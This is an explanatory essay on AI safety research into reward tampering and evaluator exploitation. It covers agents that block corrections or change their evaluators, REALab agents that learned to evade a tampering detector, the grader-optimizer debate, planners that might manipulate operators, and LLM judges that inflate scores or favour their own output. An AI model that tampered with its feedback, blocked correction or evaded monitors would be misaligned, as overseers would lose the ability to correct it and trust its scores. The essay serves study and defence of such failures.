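In the last column all the options tie, so the robot avoids both editing and blocking if they take even a small effort. But it also has no reason to avoid damaging its evaluator by accident. It might delete the scoring software to make room for photographs, because it would expect to go on shopping as before. It would also plan badly for corrections it knew about, and might fill all ten shelves the day before the household left.

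The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues compares these designs in a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the evaluator initially rewards rocks. Passing the user's square corrects the evaluator, and two other squares let the agent change the evaluator's settings. An ordinary reward-maximiser does best by changing the settings so that rocks and diamonds both earn points, then collecting both. An agent that uses its current evaluator and foresees changes to it avoids the user and collects rocks. One that ignores such changes passes the user and ends up collecting diamonds.

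Another approach is for the agent to treat the household's wishes as an unknown fact and the correction as evidence about it. Say the robot gives a probability $p$ that the household really wants three shelves. If so, accepting the correction is worth 9 and blocking it is worth 2. If the correction was a slip and they want ten, accepting is worth 3 and blocking 8. The robot accepts when

$$9p + 3(1-p) > 2p + 8(1-p)$$

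which means when $p$ is above 5/12, or about 42%. This robot can plan ahead for a correction and still welcome it. But one that is wrongly confident, with $p$ at 10%, will block, since blocking is then worth 7.4 and accepting only 3.6. Everitt and colleagues warn that such agents depend heavily on what the designer assumes about how people express their wishes. They may also be too eager for information, to the point of interrogating the user.

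A related design uses the evaluator that the household would have chosen if the robot had followed a harmless routine, such as sitting in its charger. The robot then gains nothing by persuading anyone to lower their standards. But it might ignore a genuine correction prompted by something it did, because the household wouldn't have made that correction if the robot had stayed in its charger.

### Finding the incentive in a diagram

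Everitt and colleagues find such incentives by drawing causal influence diagrams. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, circles for other events, and diamonds for the scores it tries to maximise. An arrow into an event or a score means that one thing can affect another, while an arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. The agent can gain by controlling something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a score. An ordinary reward-maximising robot has two such chains:

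$$\text{action today} \to \text{shelves tomorrow} \to \text{score tomorrow}$$

$$\text{action today} \to \text{evaluator tomorrow} \to \text{score tomorrow}$$

The designer wants the robot to use the first chain. The second is an incentive to tamper. The present-evaluator rule removes the second chain's last arrow, because today's evaluator now determines tomorrow's score, and today's evaluator was in place before the robot acted. A longer chain remains:

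$$\text{action today} \to \text{evaluator tomorrow} \to \text{action tomorrow} \to \text{later shelves} \to \text{later score}$$

This is the incentive to block corrections, since the robot can protect its later shelves by keeping its evaluator unchanged. When the robot ignores changes to its evaluator, it plans as if the arrow from tomorrow's evaluator to tomorrow's action didn't exist, which breaks the chain.

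A diagram can prove that an incentive is absent but not that it is present, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible. The proof also relies on the designer having included every arrow that belongs in the diagram. If the household reads the robot's scoring software before deciding whether to trust it with a bank card, there is an arrow from the evaluator to the household's decision, and another from that decision to the shelves. The robot could then gain by making its evaluator look more trustworthy, even if it ignored how the change would affect its own later actions. Everitt and colleagues mention a similar case, in which an agent changes its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

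### Asking about one action while carrying out another

An agent can also learn to tamper without planning to, because training makes any action that happens to raise its feedback more likely. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by changing which action the feedback is about.

In approval-based training, a person rates how good an action is, including its long-term effects, and the agent learns to choose the actions that get the best ratings. Normally the person rates the action the agent has just carried out. If that action tampered with the rating, the inflated rating reinforces it. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, $a$, and asks the person to rate the other, $k$. Training then makes $k$ more or less likely, depending on the rating.

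Suppose a robot chooses equally often between shopping, which its owner rates 8, and hacking the rating app, which its owner rates 0 but which adds 100 to the next rating. With ordinary approval, shopping earns 8 and hacking earns 100. With decoupled approval, the robot is hacking half the time whichever action it asks about, so shopping averages $8 + 50 = 58$ and hacking averages $0 + 50 = 50$. If it hacks only 1% of the time, the averages are 9 and 1. Shopping keeps its 8-point lead in both cases.

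The general argument is nearly as short. Let $\delta(k)$ be the true rating of the action in question, $c$ the amount that tampering adds, and $\pi$ the policy. The average training update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]$$

The last term splits into two factors because the robot chose $a$ and $k$ independently. The second factor is zero because the action probabilities add up to one, so an update can't raise them all. This leaves only the true ratings. Individual updates can still be far off because the extra 100 points arrive at random, but on average they don't favour hacking.

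This works only if tampering shifts every rating by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because an action may raise only its own rating. Suppose the hack convinces the owner that hacking is a good idea and changes nothing else. A robot that hacks half the time then gets an average rating of 50 for hacking and 8 for shopping, so training favours the hack. If it hacks less than 8% of the time, hacking gets an average rating below 8 and training makes the hack rarer still. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling can still help when such actions start out rare enough. Decoupling also makes the owner's job harder, because the owner has to imagine the effects of actions that the robot didn't carry out.

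### Feedback made of blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) tests designs like this in a simulated 3D world where the agent can change its own feedback by moving blocks. The distance between two blocks on the floor represents the reward or rating. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, and moving the other corrupts all later readings.

Uesato and colleagues trained agents there to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1 point each. A large apple was worth 10, and collecting it ended the episode. It was behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor. They counted an episode as tampering if the reading ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The table gives results for agents based on Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action.

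| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward through the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| True reward, not through the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The first agent went straight to the blocks, carried them around and ignored the apples. The last agent gained nothing from moving blocks, so its 6% roughly shows how often an agent disturbs them by accident. In a version that trained the policy directly, decoupling reduced tampering from 18% to 6%, the same as this baseline.

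Most of the improvement came before decoupling. An agent that maximises approval one step at a time has no reason to cross the room to reach the blocks, though it will grab one that happens to be nearby. Decoupling mostly stopped this too. The ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the experiment shows what happens with accurate, uninterrupted supervision, which a household couldn't provide.

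### An assessor that flags tampering

Byrnes would give an agent an assessor that scores how well a plan avoids manipulating the agent's own learning process, code or motives. He considers plans for such manipulation, like plans for deception, especially likely and dangerous. If the designer requires a minimum score from this assessor, the robot can't switch off its wireless connection to block the correction, even though blocking it scores 8 and accepting it scores 3. The designer could therefore keep the present-evaluator rule, which protects against accidents, and still correct the robot.

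Manipulation is hard to define. Accepting the owner's software update also changes the robot's motives, so an assessor that flagged every such change would veto the correction. Even an ordinary shopping trip affects what the robot learns next. The training examples would have to distinguish the robot's interference from changes the household makes, and cover indirect methods, such as letting the battery run flat just before an update or persuading the owner to postpone it. Byrnes also suggests checking whether an ethical person would plausibly do the same thing, though he doesn't expect this to be enough by itself.

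The apple experiments are a reason for caution, because an agent learned to tamper in ways that a detector often missed. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to recognise tampering, and it detected every episode of tampering by an agent it had not seen before. They then trained a new agent, penalising it whenever the network detected tampering and ending the episode if the network's estimated probability of tampering was above 50%. The agent eventually learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of all episodes it did so without triggering the cut-off. Byrnes's assessor would evaluate plans instead of movements and could veto them before the robot acted, so it wouldn't necessarily fail in the same way. But reward could still strengthen any plan it missed, as with the undetected lie.

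The timing of the training matters too. A new robot knows too little to undermine its assessor, and a mature one may understand why it has the assessor and approve of it. Byrnes calls the period between these stages the "Fraught Valley" and wants to make it as short as possible, for example by teaching the robot about helpfulness early and about itself late. But teaching the robot about itself late delays part of the assessor's training, because the assessor can't learn to recognise plans about the robot's own learning process until the world-model represents that process. The best time to train the assessor would be after the robot can understand its evaluator but before it can gain access to it.

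Byrnes also considers making the agent want its desires to remain open to correction. An agent that wanted this would have no reason to look for plans that the assessor misses. But the designer would have to find the idea of undisturbed correction in the world-model and make it highly desirable, which Byrnes thinks would probably require better tools for reading a network.

Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy an agent, but an agent that stops triggering it may only have learned to evade it. The household could check more directly by sending the robot small, harmless corrections without warning and confirming on a separate computer that each took effect. If the robot's battery is flat more often when an update is due, the owner should find out why.

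## Whether an agent should aim at an evaluator's score at all

Most of the safeguards so far are meant to make the evaluator harder to fool. In three essays in 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that designers should instead avoid building agents that have a reason to fool it. He calls an agent a grader-optimizer if it aims for a high score from an evaluator rather than for the thing the score is meant to measure.

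Turner doesn't object to scoring an agent during training. His argument applies even if the agent can't tamper with the evaluator, who could be imaginary. For example, an agent might aim for plans that Albert Einstein would rate highly after thinking about them for a while. It can't bribe or drug Einstein, but it can still look for a plan that would mislead him.

### Turner's argument

Turner imagines a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. She can make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. At first the two versions of the boy act alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and without noticing she rates plans more highly if they involve the teacher. The boy who cares about her ratings starts spending more time near the gym. If he became vastly more intelligent, he might discover that a strange scribble on a blackboard would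 make his model of her return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine, which would matter to him but not to the boy who cares about working hard.

The argument starts from the claim that an agent that wants high evaluations is aligned to the evaluations, which is close to true by definition. If a designer fully succeeds in making the pantry robot want high scores, the robot will care about flour only as a way to get them.

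Turner then claims that a strong planner with this aim will look for inputs that fool the evaluator, since those get the highest scores. He accepts that the problem depends on how many different plans the agent can express, and that it should be mild if the agent has only a few possible actions. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, pointed out to him that it also disappears if the evaluator gives 1 to a single plan written out in advance and 0 to everything else. In that case, though, the designer already has the plan and doesn't need the agent to find it.

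The next premise is that no evaluator is likely to withstand such a search. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train one that is secure against a planner of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter. Checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one, but he thinks this no longer holds when the planner knows how the checker works and writes the plan to mislead it. Simple goals don't seem to help, because an evaluator of plans for planting flowers would have to resist the same tricks as an evaluator of plans for improving the world. These percentages are Turner's judgment, and the premise could be wrong for some evaluators, since the harm from a long search depends on the kind of errors an evaluator makes.

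He concludes that the design is unsound because it sets two parts of one system against each other. He borrows a comparison with a toaster that has a heating element for the bread and a tiny refrigerator to cool it again. The present-evaluator rule doesn't fix this, because the boy who wants high ratings already judges every future by his present model of his mother.

### Values that steer the search

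Turner's alternative for the pantry would be a robot that cares about stocked shelves. He defines a value as a learned influence on decisions that operates in certain situations. Someone who values candy has thousands of these influences. One might set the goal of getting candy when they are hungry and some is within reach, and another might make them salivate when they hear the word "candy". They would still value candy if they stopped salivating at the word. Turner therefore thinks values can be imperfect in many small ways without causing disaster, as long as nothing in the agent searches for whatever activates them most strongly.

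He describes how the boy who cares about hard work might think on his first day back at school. When his friends start talking about a video game, the boy predicts that if he stays, he'll still be thinking about the game in his maths class. He wants to work hard, so he looks for a way to prevent this. He asks one friend about a homework problem and starts walking away. His wish to work hard determined what he thought about and what he did, but he never tried to think of a plan that he would rate as very hard-working.

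Turner also sketches code for an agent that values diamonds. The agent begins with an empty plan, asks a generative model for five possible changes, and adopts the first one that increases the number of diamonds it expects. Since this agent has both a generator and an evaluator, Turner is objecting to making the evaluator's output the goal, not to separating the two.

He also claims that reflective agents, which can think about their own thinking, will avoid thoughts that would trick them into misapplying their own values. Choosing what to think about is a decision, so an agent's values influence it too. Suppose the pantry robot can spend an hour planning in either of two ways.

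| Way to spend the hour | Predicted score of the resulting plan | Predicted shelves stocked |
|---|---|---|
| Compare ten shopping trips | 8 | 8 |
| Look for whatever plan the evaluator rates highest | 10 | 4 |

A grader-optimizer chooses the second way and a robot that values stocked shelves chooses the first, even if both have the same flawed evaluator. But the robot predicts four shelves only if it knows that its evaluator can be fooled. A robot that trusted its evaluator completely would expect the second way to stock ten shelves, and would choose it for that reason.

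Turner agrees that agents with values can make serious mistakes of this kind. One reader suggested that the boy might read popular neuroscience, conclude that brain surgery would make him less distractible, and ask a friend to operate. Turner replied that the boy could make this error but wouldn't be looking for it. He also expects values to mislead each other sometimes. For example, a person's taste for luxury might lead them to consider buying a golden laptop and to focus on how the purchase would help the economy, so that their altruism favors it too. He thinks a smart enough agent would settle such conflicts by a kind of internal agreement. Until then, part of the agent can still gain by misleading another part, although the agent as a whole doesn't want to be misled.

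In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research organisation FAR AI makes a related distinction between flaws in a main system and flaws in a helper system, such as a reward model, that assists in aligning it. FAR AI subjectively rates many proposals that use a helper as having a high risk that the main system will exploit it, and all of them as having some risk. It worries less about flaws in the main system, because a system that is aligned but can be fooled need not be dangerous. This fits Turner's view that a flaw matters most when something has an incentive to find it.

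### What if the values are slightly wrong?

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agrees that agents may exploit their evaluators but doesn't think this shows that values are the safer target. In nearly every proposal he considers promising, people supply information about what is good that affects which plans the agent selects. If something goes slightly wrong in that process, a capable agent will select strongly for the wrong thing. For example, the mother might accidentally make the boy value challenging things that require hard work. He would then take harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades.

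Turner answered that values don't have to be exactly right. Someone who loves pink diamonds and someone who loves white ones would both make diamonds, even if they became superintelligent. A person could have a strange value that takes over whenever they see a particular QR code, and their life would probably go much the same.

Shah replied that he was worried about training that rewards the wrong thing, not about a value that lacks a few of its parts. A trainer might mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward the agent for it. Or the trainer might reward an agent that was thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, and the agent might then fill the universe with quartz. Similarly, if the householder rewards the pantry robot for a shelf of boxes without opening them, the robot may come to value boxes. It could then fill the pantry with empty ones without trying to fool anybody.

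A defender of Turner's position answered that a grader-optimizer needs two things to go right. The designer has to make the agent aim at the evaluator's score, and the evaluator has to withstand anything the agent can think of. An agent with values needs only the right aim. If the designer instils the intended aim half the time and the evaluator holds up a tenth of the time (invented figures), and these are independent, the chances of success are

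$$0.5 \times 0.1 = 5\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 50\%$$

Shah doubts that they are independent. To instil the right value, the designer must judge the agent's plans accurately during training, or the rewards will strengthen the wrong thoughts. In the extreme case, training instils the right value only when the designer has an evaluator that could have withstood an agent aiming at its score. Both designs then succeed at most 10% of the time. Shah admits this argument is loose. A designer might need to solve only 80% of the problem of judging plans to instil good values, but more than 99% of it to withstand an agent that aims at the score. If so, Turner's design would still have a large advantage.

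Shah also thinks Turner pictures too weak an evaluator. An evaluator that saw only an instruction to make a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond would be easy to fool. A better one would also see the reasoning that produced the plan, and perhaps the agent's whole training history. It could reject any plan that made the agent much smarter without improving the evaluator to match. Turner objects that the agent can look for inputs that fool these extra checks too. He adds that the evaluator's scores could be inconsistent even without trickery, because it grades each plan without knowing what it gave the others. Asked to rate the kindness of a plan to help at a soup kitchen, it might as easily answer 20 as 0.1, and a clever planner could exploit the inconsistency.

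Shah thinks any agent may have to keep its own search from changing its goal. If an agent that values diamonds finds a cheaper process that leaves some impurities in them, it has to work out how impure a diamond can be before it stops being a diamond. The same question comes up with every further saving.

The defender thought the deeper problem was to understand the reasons behind a model's decisions. With good tools for this, a designer could directly shape an agent to want the right things. The same tools could restrain a grader-optimizer, but someone would have to maintain the restraint for as long as the agent ran, and the agent would have no wish to keep it. Shah replied that people often can't say what they want an agent to want, and would prefer it to follow a process, such as doing one piece of scientific work and nothing else. He expected a third kind of design to suit such tasks,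 but between these two he would choose the grader-optimizer. By the end, the defender agreed that instilling values wasn't obviously the more promising approach, but still favoured it on balance.

### A few plans or a great many

Turner thinks people avoid the worst of this problem partly because they consider so few plans. If he is choosing between three research projects and is grumpy when he thinks about the second, he may reject it even if it is the best, but he doesn't expect that mistake to be fatal.

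Shah answers that considering only two or three plans isn't safe in itself, because a generator produces the plans and they aren't random. If the pantry robot's generator has learned from thousands of scores, it did much of its searching in training. The three plans it proposes tonight may be the three that benefit most from the evaluator's mistakes.

Another commenter said people have good reason to search widely, since a longer search also turns up unusually good plans. He tries to improve his own judgment so that he can safely search further. He asked whether comparing a great many plans would make him a grader-optimizer. Turner said it wouldn't, because the wide search is a side effect of pursuing something else. Such a person wouldn't strongly want to be given the plan he would rate highest, except perhaps out of curiosity.

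A wide search may also be hard to avoid. In a comment on *some of my disagreements with list of lethalities*, a reader told Turner that an agent sometimes has no behaviour to copy and can't get enough practice by playing against itself, so it has to plan with a world-model and optimise a learned estimate of reward.

A longer exchange concerned "liemonds", imaginary stones that an agent's evaluator can't distinguish from diamonds and that are much easier to make. One side expected any good planner to discover them, because they are the easiest way to get a high score. The other side replied that the agent uses its planner to find ways to get diamonds, not ways to get a high score. On this view, the agent gets real diamonds by studying geology or visiting jewellers, and each success strengthens those habits, but it has never been rewarded for looking for loopholes in its idea of a diamond.

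The critic replied that intelligent planners consider ideas they have never been rewarded for. For example, someone who wants to save lives may consider uploading minds to a computer, even though all their past experience involved living bodies. The critic also described how training could leave the generator's bad habits in place. Suppose the generator finds a trick that gets a high score, a person marks the result as bad, and training lowers the evaluator's estimate. That trick no longer scores well, but the generator has not been penalised for trying tricks. If it finds new ones often enough, the occasional high scores may sustain the habit. The defender expected the habit to lose influence anyway, because it would go unrewarded between successes while honest methods continued to be rewarded.

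They also disagreed about how much a good generator protects a weak evaluator. The defender offered to bet that if someone generated 10,000 images with a network that makes realistic faces, and kept the five that an easily fooled face detector scored highest, all five would still be faces. The critic thought this might well be true, but said that choosing one image out of 10,000 is like halving the set only about 13 times. With a strong enough search, the critic argued, even this generator could eventually produce an image that fools the detector.

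### An evaluator that distrusts itself

Vivek Hebbar, commenting on Turner's essays, proposed an evaluator that treats itself as an approximation. Let $U$ be the ideal standard, $\hat U$ the evaluator's estimate of it, and $p_n$ the plan with the highest estimate among $n$ candidates. The estimate $\hat U(p_n)$ can only rise or stay the same as the agent adds candidates. Hebbar's evaluator instead scores the search itself by the real worth it expects from the winner:

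$$\mathbb{E}\left[U(p_n)\right]$$

The evaluator takes into account that some plans would get high ratings they don't deserve, and that a wide search would find them. So it gives a low score to the plan of searching for whatever it rates highest, and the agent doesn't carry out that search.

This would work only if the evaluator correctly modeled the kinds of errors it makes. In the earlier example of rare huge errors, the highest-scoring of 100 plans was worth 2.3 on average, and the highest-scoring of 10,000 was worth nothing. An evaluator that modeled those errors correctly would stop at around 100 plans. One that modeled its errors as normally distributed would predict a value of 2.7 for the highest-scoring of 10,000 plans, keep searching, and end up with a plan worth nothing.

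Hebbar's evaluator would also replace itself with a better one. That should make it easier to correct, but it has to use its present judgment to compare replacements, so it could overrate a bad one.

A commenter asked what standard such an evaluator would measure itself against. Hebbar had suggested an idealised set of preferences, roughly what the agent would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. The commenter said he didn't know his own idealised preferences, and asked what he had been approximating before he first read about the idea on a blog. He believes he can be fooled because he has done things he later regretted and sees other people talked into crazy ideas. He tries to improve by looking for patterns in these mistakes, doing more philosophy and consulting selected people, without a finished standard to compare himself with.

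Another suggestion was to compare the agent's foresight with its hindsight. Someone who expects to like coffee and then finds it disgusting learns that their earlier judgment was wrong. The same comparison exposes the pantry robot's mistake if it orders from the wholesaler that delivers late. It fails for the plan to rewrite the scoring software, because after the rewrite the robot scores that plan a ten.

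The robot could measure itself by the weekly count of packets, but then a plan to fill flour packets with sand would score highly. It could instead try to approximate what the household really wants. That is a better standard, but the robot cannot observe it, so it would need accurate beliefs about how the household's words and choices reveal those wishes, like the robot that treats a correction as evidence. Hebbar's proposal can make an agent suspicious of its own highest ratings, but the designer still has to supply the standard.

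Turner doesn't think people have an idealised standard of this kind behind their ordinary values. Shah adds that a grader-optimizer can also worry about errors. Turner gives the example of Bill, who wants only to believe that he has acquired diamonds. Shah points out that even Bill might study consciousness before putting electrodes in his brain, in case the person who enjoyed the belief afterwards was no longer him.

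### Systems that only write plans down

A designer might try to avoid this dispute by building a system that has no aims in the world and only proposes plans for people to carry out. In September 2021, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, asked Yudkowsky about a system that makes much better plans than any human but just writes them down. Yudkowsky asked what criterion it would use to select them. He argued that if a system designs a dangerous molecule, having a person read the DNA sequence and email it to a laboratory is not obviously safer than letting the system send it directly.

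Yudkowsky replied that even if the system wasn't trying to win anyone's approval, its plans would still be ones that lead to high-scoring outcomes when people follow them. He thought the danger came from the task itself, not from how a system carries it out.

Ngo then suggested a planner that considers only hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and might be somewhat safer. But someone could give the planner the real world as its hypothetical situation, which would make it dangerous without any internal change. Training might also fail to produce a system whose goals concern only hypothetical situations. And a plan that would harm its readers in an imagined situation might harm its real readers too.

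Ngo asked whether training could get a system to spend 99% of its time on the task and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system that designs tiny machines and spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal. He said the share would have to be so small that the system never completed the thought. Ngo also thought that a system allowed to give only a short, high-level description would have less room for manipulation. Yudkowsky replied that he could easily write a safe program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!", but that finding a short plan that was useful would take a lot of difficult reasoning. He thought the danger lay in that reasoning.

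In the pantry example, the wholesaler delivers late whether the robot places the order or prints it out for the householder to place. A printout lets the householder refuse, but this check depends on how well they understand the plan. Anyone would refuse a plan plainly described as rewriting the scoring software. If the plan appears as a page of settings for the robot's next update, the householder may type them in.

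This problem affects Turner's design as well as grader-optimizers. An agent that wants the right thing has no reason to fool its own evaluator, but it can still overrate a plan by mistake, which does the same damage. But Yudkowsky's argument doesn't show that every planner is equally dangerous. He agreed with Ngo that AI systems could already beat people at quite a few tasks without being general enough to try to take over the world. He expected this to be much harder to achieve for the most demanding tasks, just as it is hard to train a car to drive well only if it is painted red.

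### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Part of the dispute is about what "optimizing for a grader" means. One commenter distinguished two senses. In the first, an agent's decisions run through an evaluator, which in people would be valence. This is almost a tautology, since it amounts to saying that people do what they feel motivated to do. In the second, the agent thinks about its evaluator and tries to get high scores from it, as a hedonist pursues pleasure. Turner agreed with this distinction and objects only to the second. Whether someone who compares a great many plans is a grader-optimizer therefore depends largely on how the term is used.

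Shah and Turner also use the word "error" differently. If the pantry robot values boxes but the household wants food, Shah says a plan to buy empty boxes scores too high, because he measures it against what people want. Turner says the robot has made no error by its own standard, and compares it to a child who likes mocha when the parent likes latte. Both would call the result bad, since the household goes hungry.

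Whether training has produced a robot that aims at food or at the score is a question of fact. To test this, the designer could offer the robot a sealed plan that an enormous search has found to have the highest possible score, then show it convincing evidence that the plan leaves the shelves empty. A robot that wants food should lose interest, while one that wants the score should still try to open the plan. Without the evidence, a robot that wants food but trusts its evaluator would also want the plan.

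Shah's guess about 80% and 99% can also be tested. A researcher could train both kinds of agent with feedback that is wrong 1%, 5% or 20% of the time, then count the packets each one puts on the shelves. If the agents fail at about the same error rate, Shah is right that the two designs share one underlying problem. If the agent with values tolerates many more mistakes, Turner's design has an advantage.

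The researcher could test whether reflection protects an agent by planting a flaw in each agent's evaluator, telling both agents that some flaw exists, and giving them more and more time to plan. Turner's view predicts that the grader-optimizer will exploit the flaw more often as its search grows, while the other agent avoids it. If both exploit it equally often, the critics are right that a capable planner will find plans that exploit the flaw whatever it wants. Both agents would need to be able to reason about their own evaluators, because Turner doesn't claim that a simpler agent would be protected.

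## What language models show about independent evaluation

Such tests require agents in which a researcher can join or separate the generator and the evaluator. Language models make this easy, because one model can write a shopping plan in response to one prompt and grade it in response to another. A researcher can use the same model and conversation history for both roles, the same model with different histories, or two different models, and then compare the resulting grades with human grades. The results also matter in practice, because developers now use models to grade other models' answers in benchmarks and training.

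### How much carries over to a brain-like agent

Byrnes would expect little of this to carry over. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he calls language models and reinforcement-learning agents profoundly different kinds of algorithm, and says that nobody can extrapolate from one to the other. He thinks language models get most of their abilities by imitating human text. In his view, this helps explain why chatbots usually follow instructions in a common-sense way, but it also limits how far they can work things out beyond what people already know. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* mentions evidence against that limit, AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis that produced new mathematics. Byrnes could reply that developers now add a lot of reinforcement learning to the imitation, but this would make the models more like the agents he worries about.

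There is some evidence on each side of his other contrast, that brains store beliefs and desires separately and language models don't. The models that Taufeeque and colleagues trained came to describe cheating as more acceptable, so reward had changed something like a belief. A reader of *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* gave another example, in which researchers trained a small add-on to a model together with a probe for made-up claims. The model became more cautious in what it asserted, although nothing else in the training rewarded caution.

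However, a new probe could still detect the cheating models' deception, so reward had left some accurate information in place. This doesn't show that beliefs and desires have separate parameters, which Byrnes's safeguard would need. Another reader doubted the contrast's account of the brain, because he could imagine a separate system that rewards moving an object from one place to another, but not one that rewards anything as complicated as caring about other people's states of mind.

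If the same parameters both generate and evaluate thoughts, any independence between generation and evaluation has to come from something else, such as giving each different inputs.

### A judge that has read the earlier drafts

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models. In each run, the same model played author and judge. The experiment started with 23 college application essays written by people. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, the author rewrote it, and the cycle ran five times. Three human raters then scored each version using the same instructions. No rater saw more than one version from the same series, so earlier drafts couldn't influence their scores.

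With GPT-3.5, the judge and the people gave the original essays similar scores. After that, the judge's scores rose well above the people's and stayed high, while the people's scores fell in the last round. The two agreed closely only on grammar and punctuation, which kept improving. On depth, detail and style, the people saw no improvement after the first round, or saw the essays get worse.

Pan and colleagues also had a second copy of the judge grade each version without seeing the earlier drafts or feedback. It had the same parameters and instructions, but its scores stayed close to the scores people gave. The inflated scores therefore didn't come simply from using a model as the judge.

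To test how the history affected the scores, the researchers let each role see either one or three earlier rounds. When author and judge saw the same number, the judge's scores clearly differed from the people's, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The amount of text can't explain this, because one role in each mixed setting saw three rounds, yet the gap was clear even when both roles saw only one. With only 23 essays, though, the study could have missed a modest gap in the mixed settings.

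Pan and colleagues suspect that the growing history shared by author and judge leads them to misread the scoring instructions in the same way. Shared parameters presumably make this easier, but they weren't enough by themselves, since the copy without the history had the same parameters.

This experiment didn't change the model's parameters, so a stop-gradient would have made no difference. The conversation carried the scores to the author and the author's drafts to the judge. If the pantry robot used a language model to revise its shopping plans, its designer could start a fresh copy of the model and show it only the final plan. This takes almost no extra effort, but it doesn't remove mistakes the model makes even on a first reading.

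GPT-4's scores were less inflated, and human ratings of its essays rose in the later rounds. Pan and colleagues took this to suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem. They didn't test a different model as the judge.

### When a model prefers its own answers

A fresh copy may also favour text that the same model wrote. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery and colleagues used one model to generate text, evaluate text, and identify whether it had written a given text. Self-preference means the model favours its own output over text by people or other models, and self-recognition means it can tell which output is its own. A model could in principle show either one without the other. The researchers don't claim that a model has any notion of itself.

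In the experiments, models could identify their own text more often than chance, and when the researchers trained them to do it better, their self-preference also grew. Removing the author's name from a plan may therefore not be enough to make the grading fair, because a model may still recognize its own writing.

But a model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this by checking whether the preferred answer was objectively better. Models that did a task well were also more accurate judges of it, and much of the self-preference in capable models was legitimate. Harmful self-preference, where a model favours its own answer over a better one, appeared mainly on questions the judge had got wrong. Stronger models got fewer questions wrong, but on those questions they were more biased towards their own answers.

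These invented figures show how both findings can hold. Each judge compares its own answer with a rival's on 100 questions, and exactly one of the two is right each time.

| Judge | Own answer right | Picks it | Own answer wrong | Picks it anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 50 | 45 | 50 | 20 |
| Stronger model | 80 | 78 | 20 | 12 |

The stronger model looks more biased because it picks its own answer 90 times, compared with 65 for the weaker one. It still makes fewer bad choices in total, since it picks its own wrong answer 12 times instead of 20 and rejects its own right answer twice instead of five times. But when its own answer is wrong, it sticks with it 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the weaker model. A developer who wants the most accurate grades overall should therefore use the stronger judge, but should look for a different one if the goal is to catch the stronger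 model's own mistakes.

Letting the judge write a long chain of reasoning before its verdict reduced the harmful bias. Working through the problem again may help the model find its earlier mistake. People who rely on that reasoning to supervise the judge also need to keep it out of the training signal, as Google's training incident showed.

### Different models, the same mistakes

Using another company's model as the judge seems an obvious way to avoid self-preference. Goel and colleagues give a reason to expect less from this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They measured how similar two models are by how much their mistakes overlap, after allowing for the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce. In simplified form, the measure is

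$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

where $A$ is how often the two models agree, and $A_0$ is how often they would agree if their mistakes were independent. (The full version uses the probabilities that the models assign to each answer, not just their final choices.)

Suppose two models each get 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions right. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82% ($A_0$). If they actually agree on 90%, then $\kappa = 0.08/0.18 \approx 0.44$. They are both wrong on 5% of the questions, so each shares half its mistakes with the other. Someone who saw only the 90% agreement might take it as a sign that both were reliable.

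Goel and colleagues found that model judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, so the bias extends beyond a model's own text. They also found that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as models become more capable. This is a problem because people find it harder to spot capable models' mistakes and are therefore likely to leave more of the checking to other models.

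An ordinary accuracy test can hide this similarity. Suppose a generator gets 10% of its tasks wrong, and a developer tests three judges on mistakes from many different sources. Two judges miss 10% of these mistakes and the third misses 30%. But one of the two more accurate judges is so similar to the generator that it misses half of the generator's mistakes.

| Judge | Mistakes missed in the test | This generator's mistakes missed | Mistakes that get through in 1,000 tasks |
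|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, with independent misses | 10% | 10% | 10 (1%) |
| Accurate, but similar to the generator | 10% | 50% | 50 (5%) |
| Less accurate, with independent misses | 30% | 30% | 30 (3%) |

The test can't distinguish the first judge from the second, although the second lets through five times as many mistakes. The less accurate judge is also a better choice than the similar one. Better generators have been found to make better judges, but a more capable judge loses some of that advantage if it also resembles the model it is checking. Adding another judge with the same blind spot as the second would still leave all 50 mistakes.

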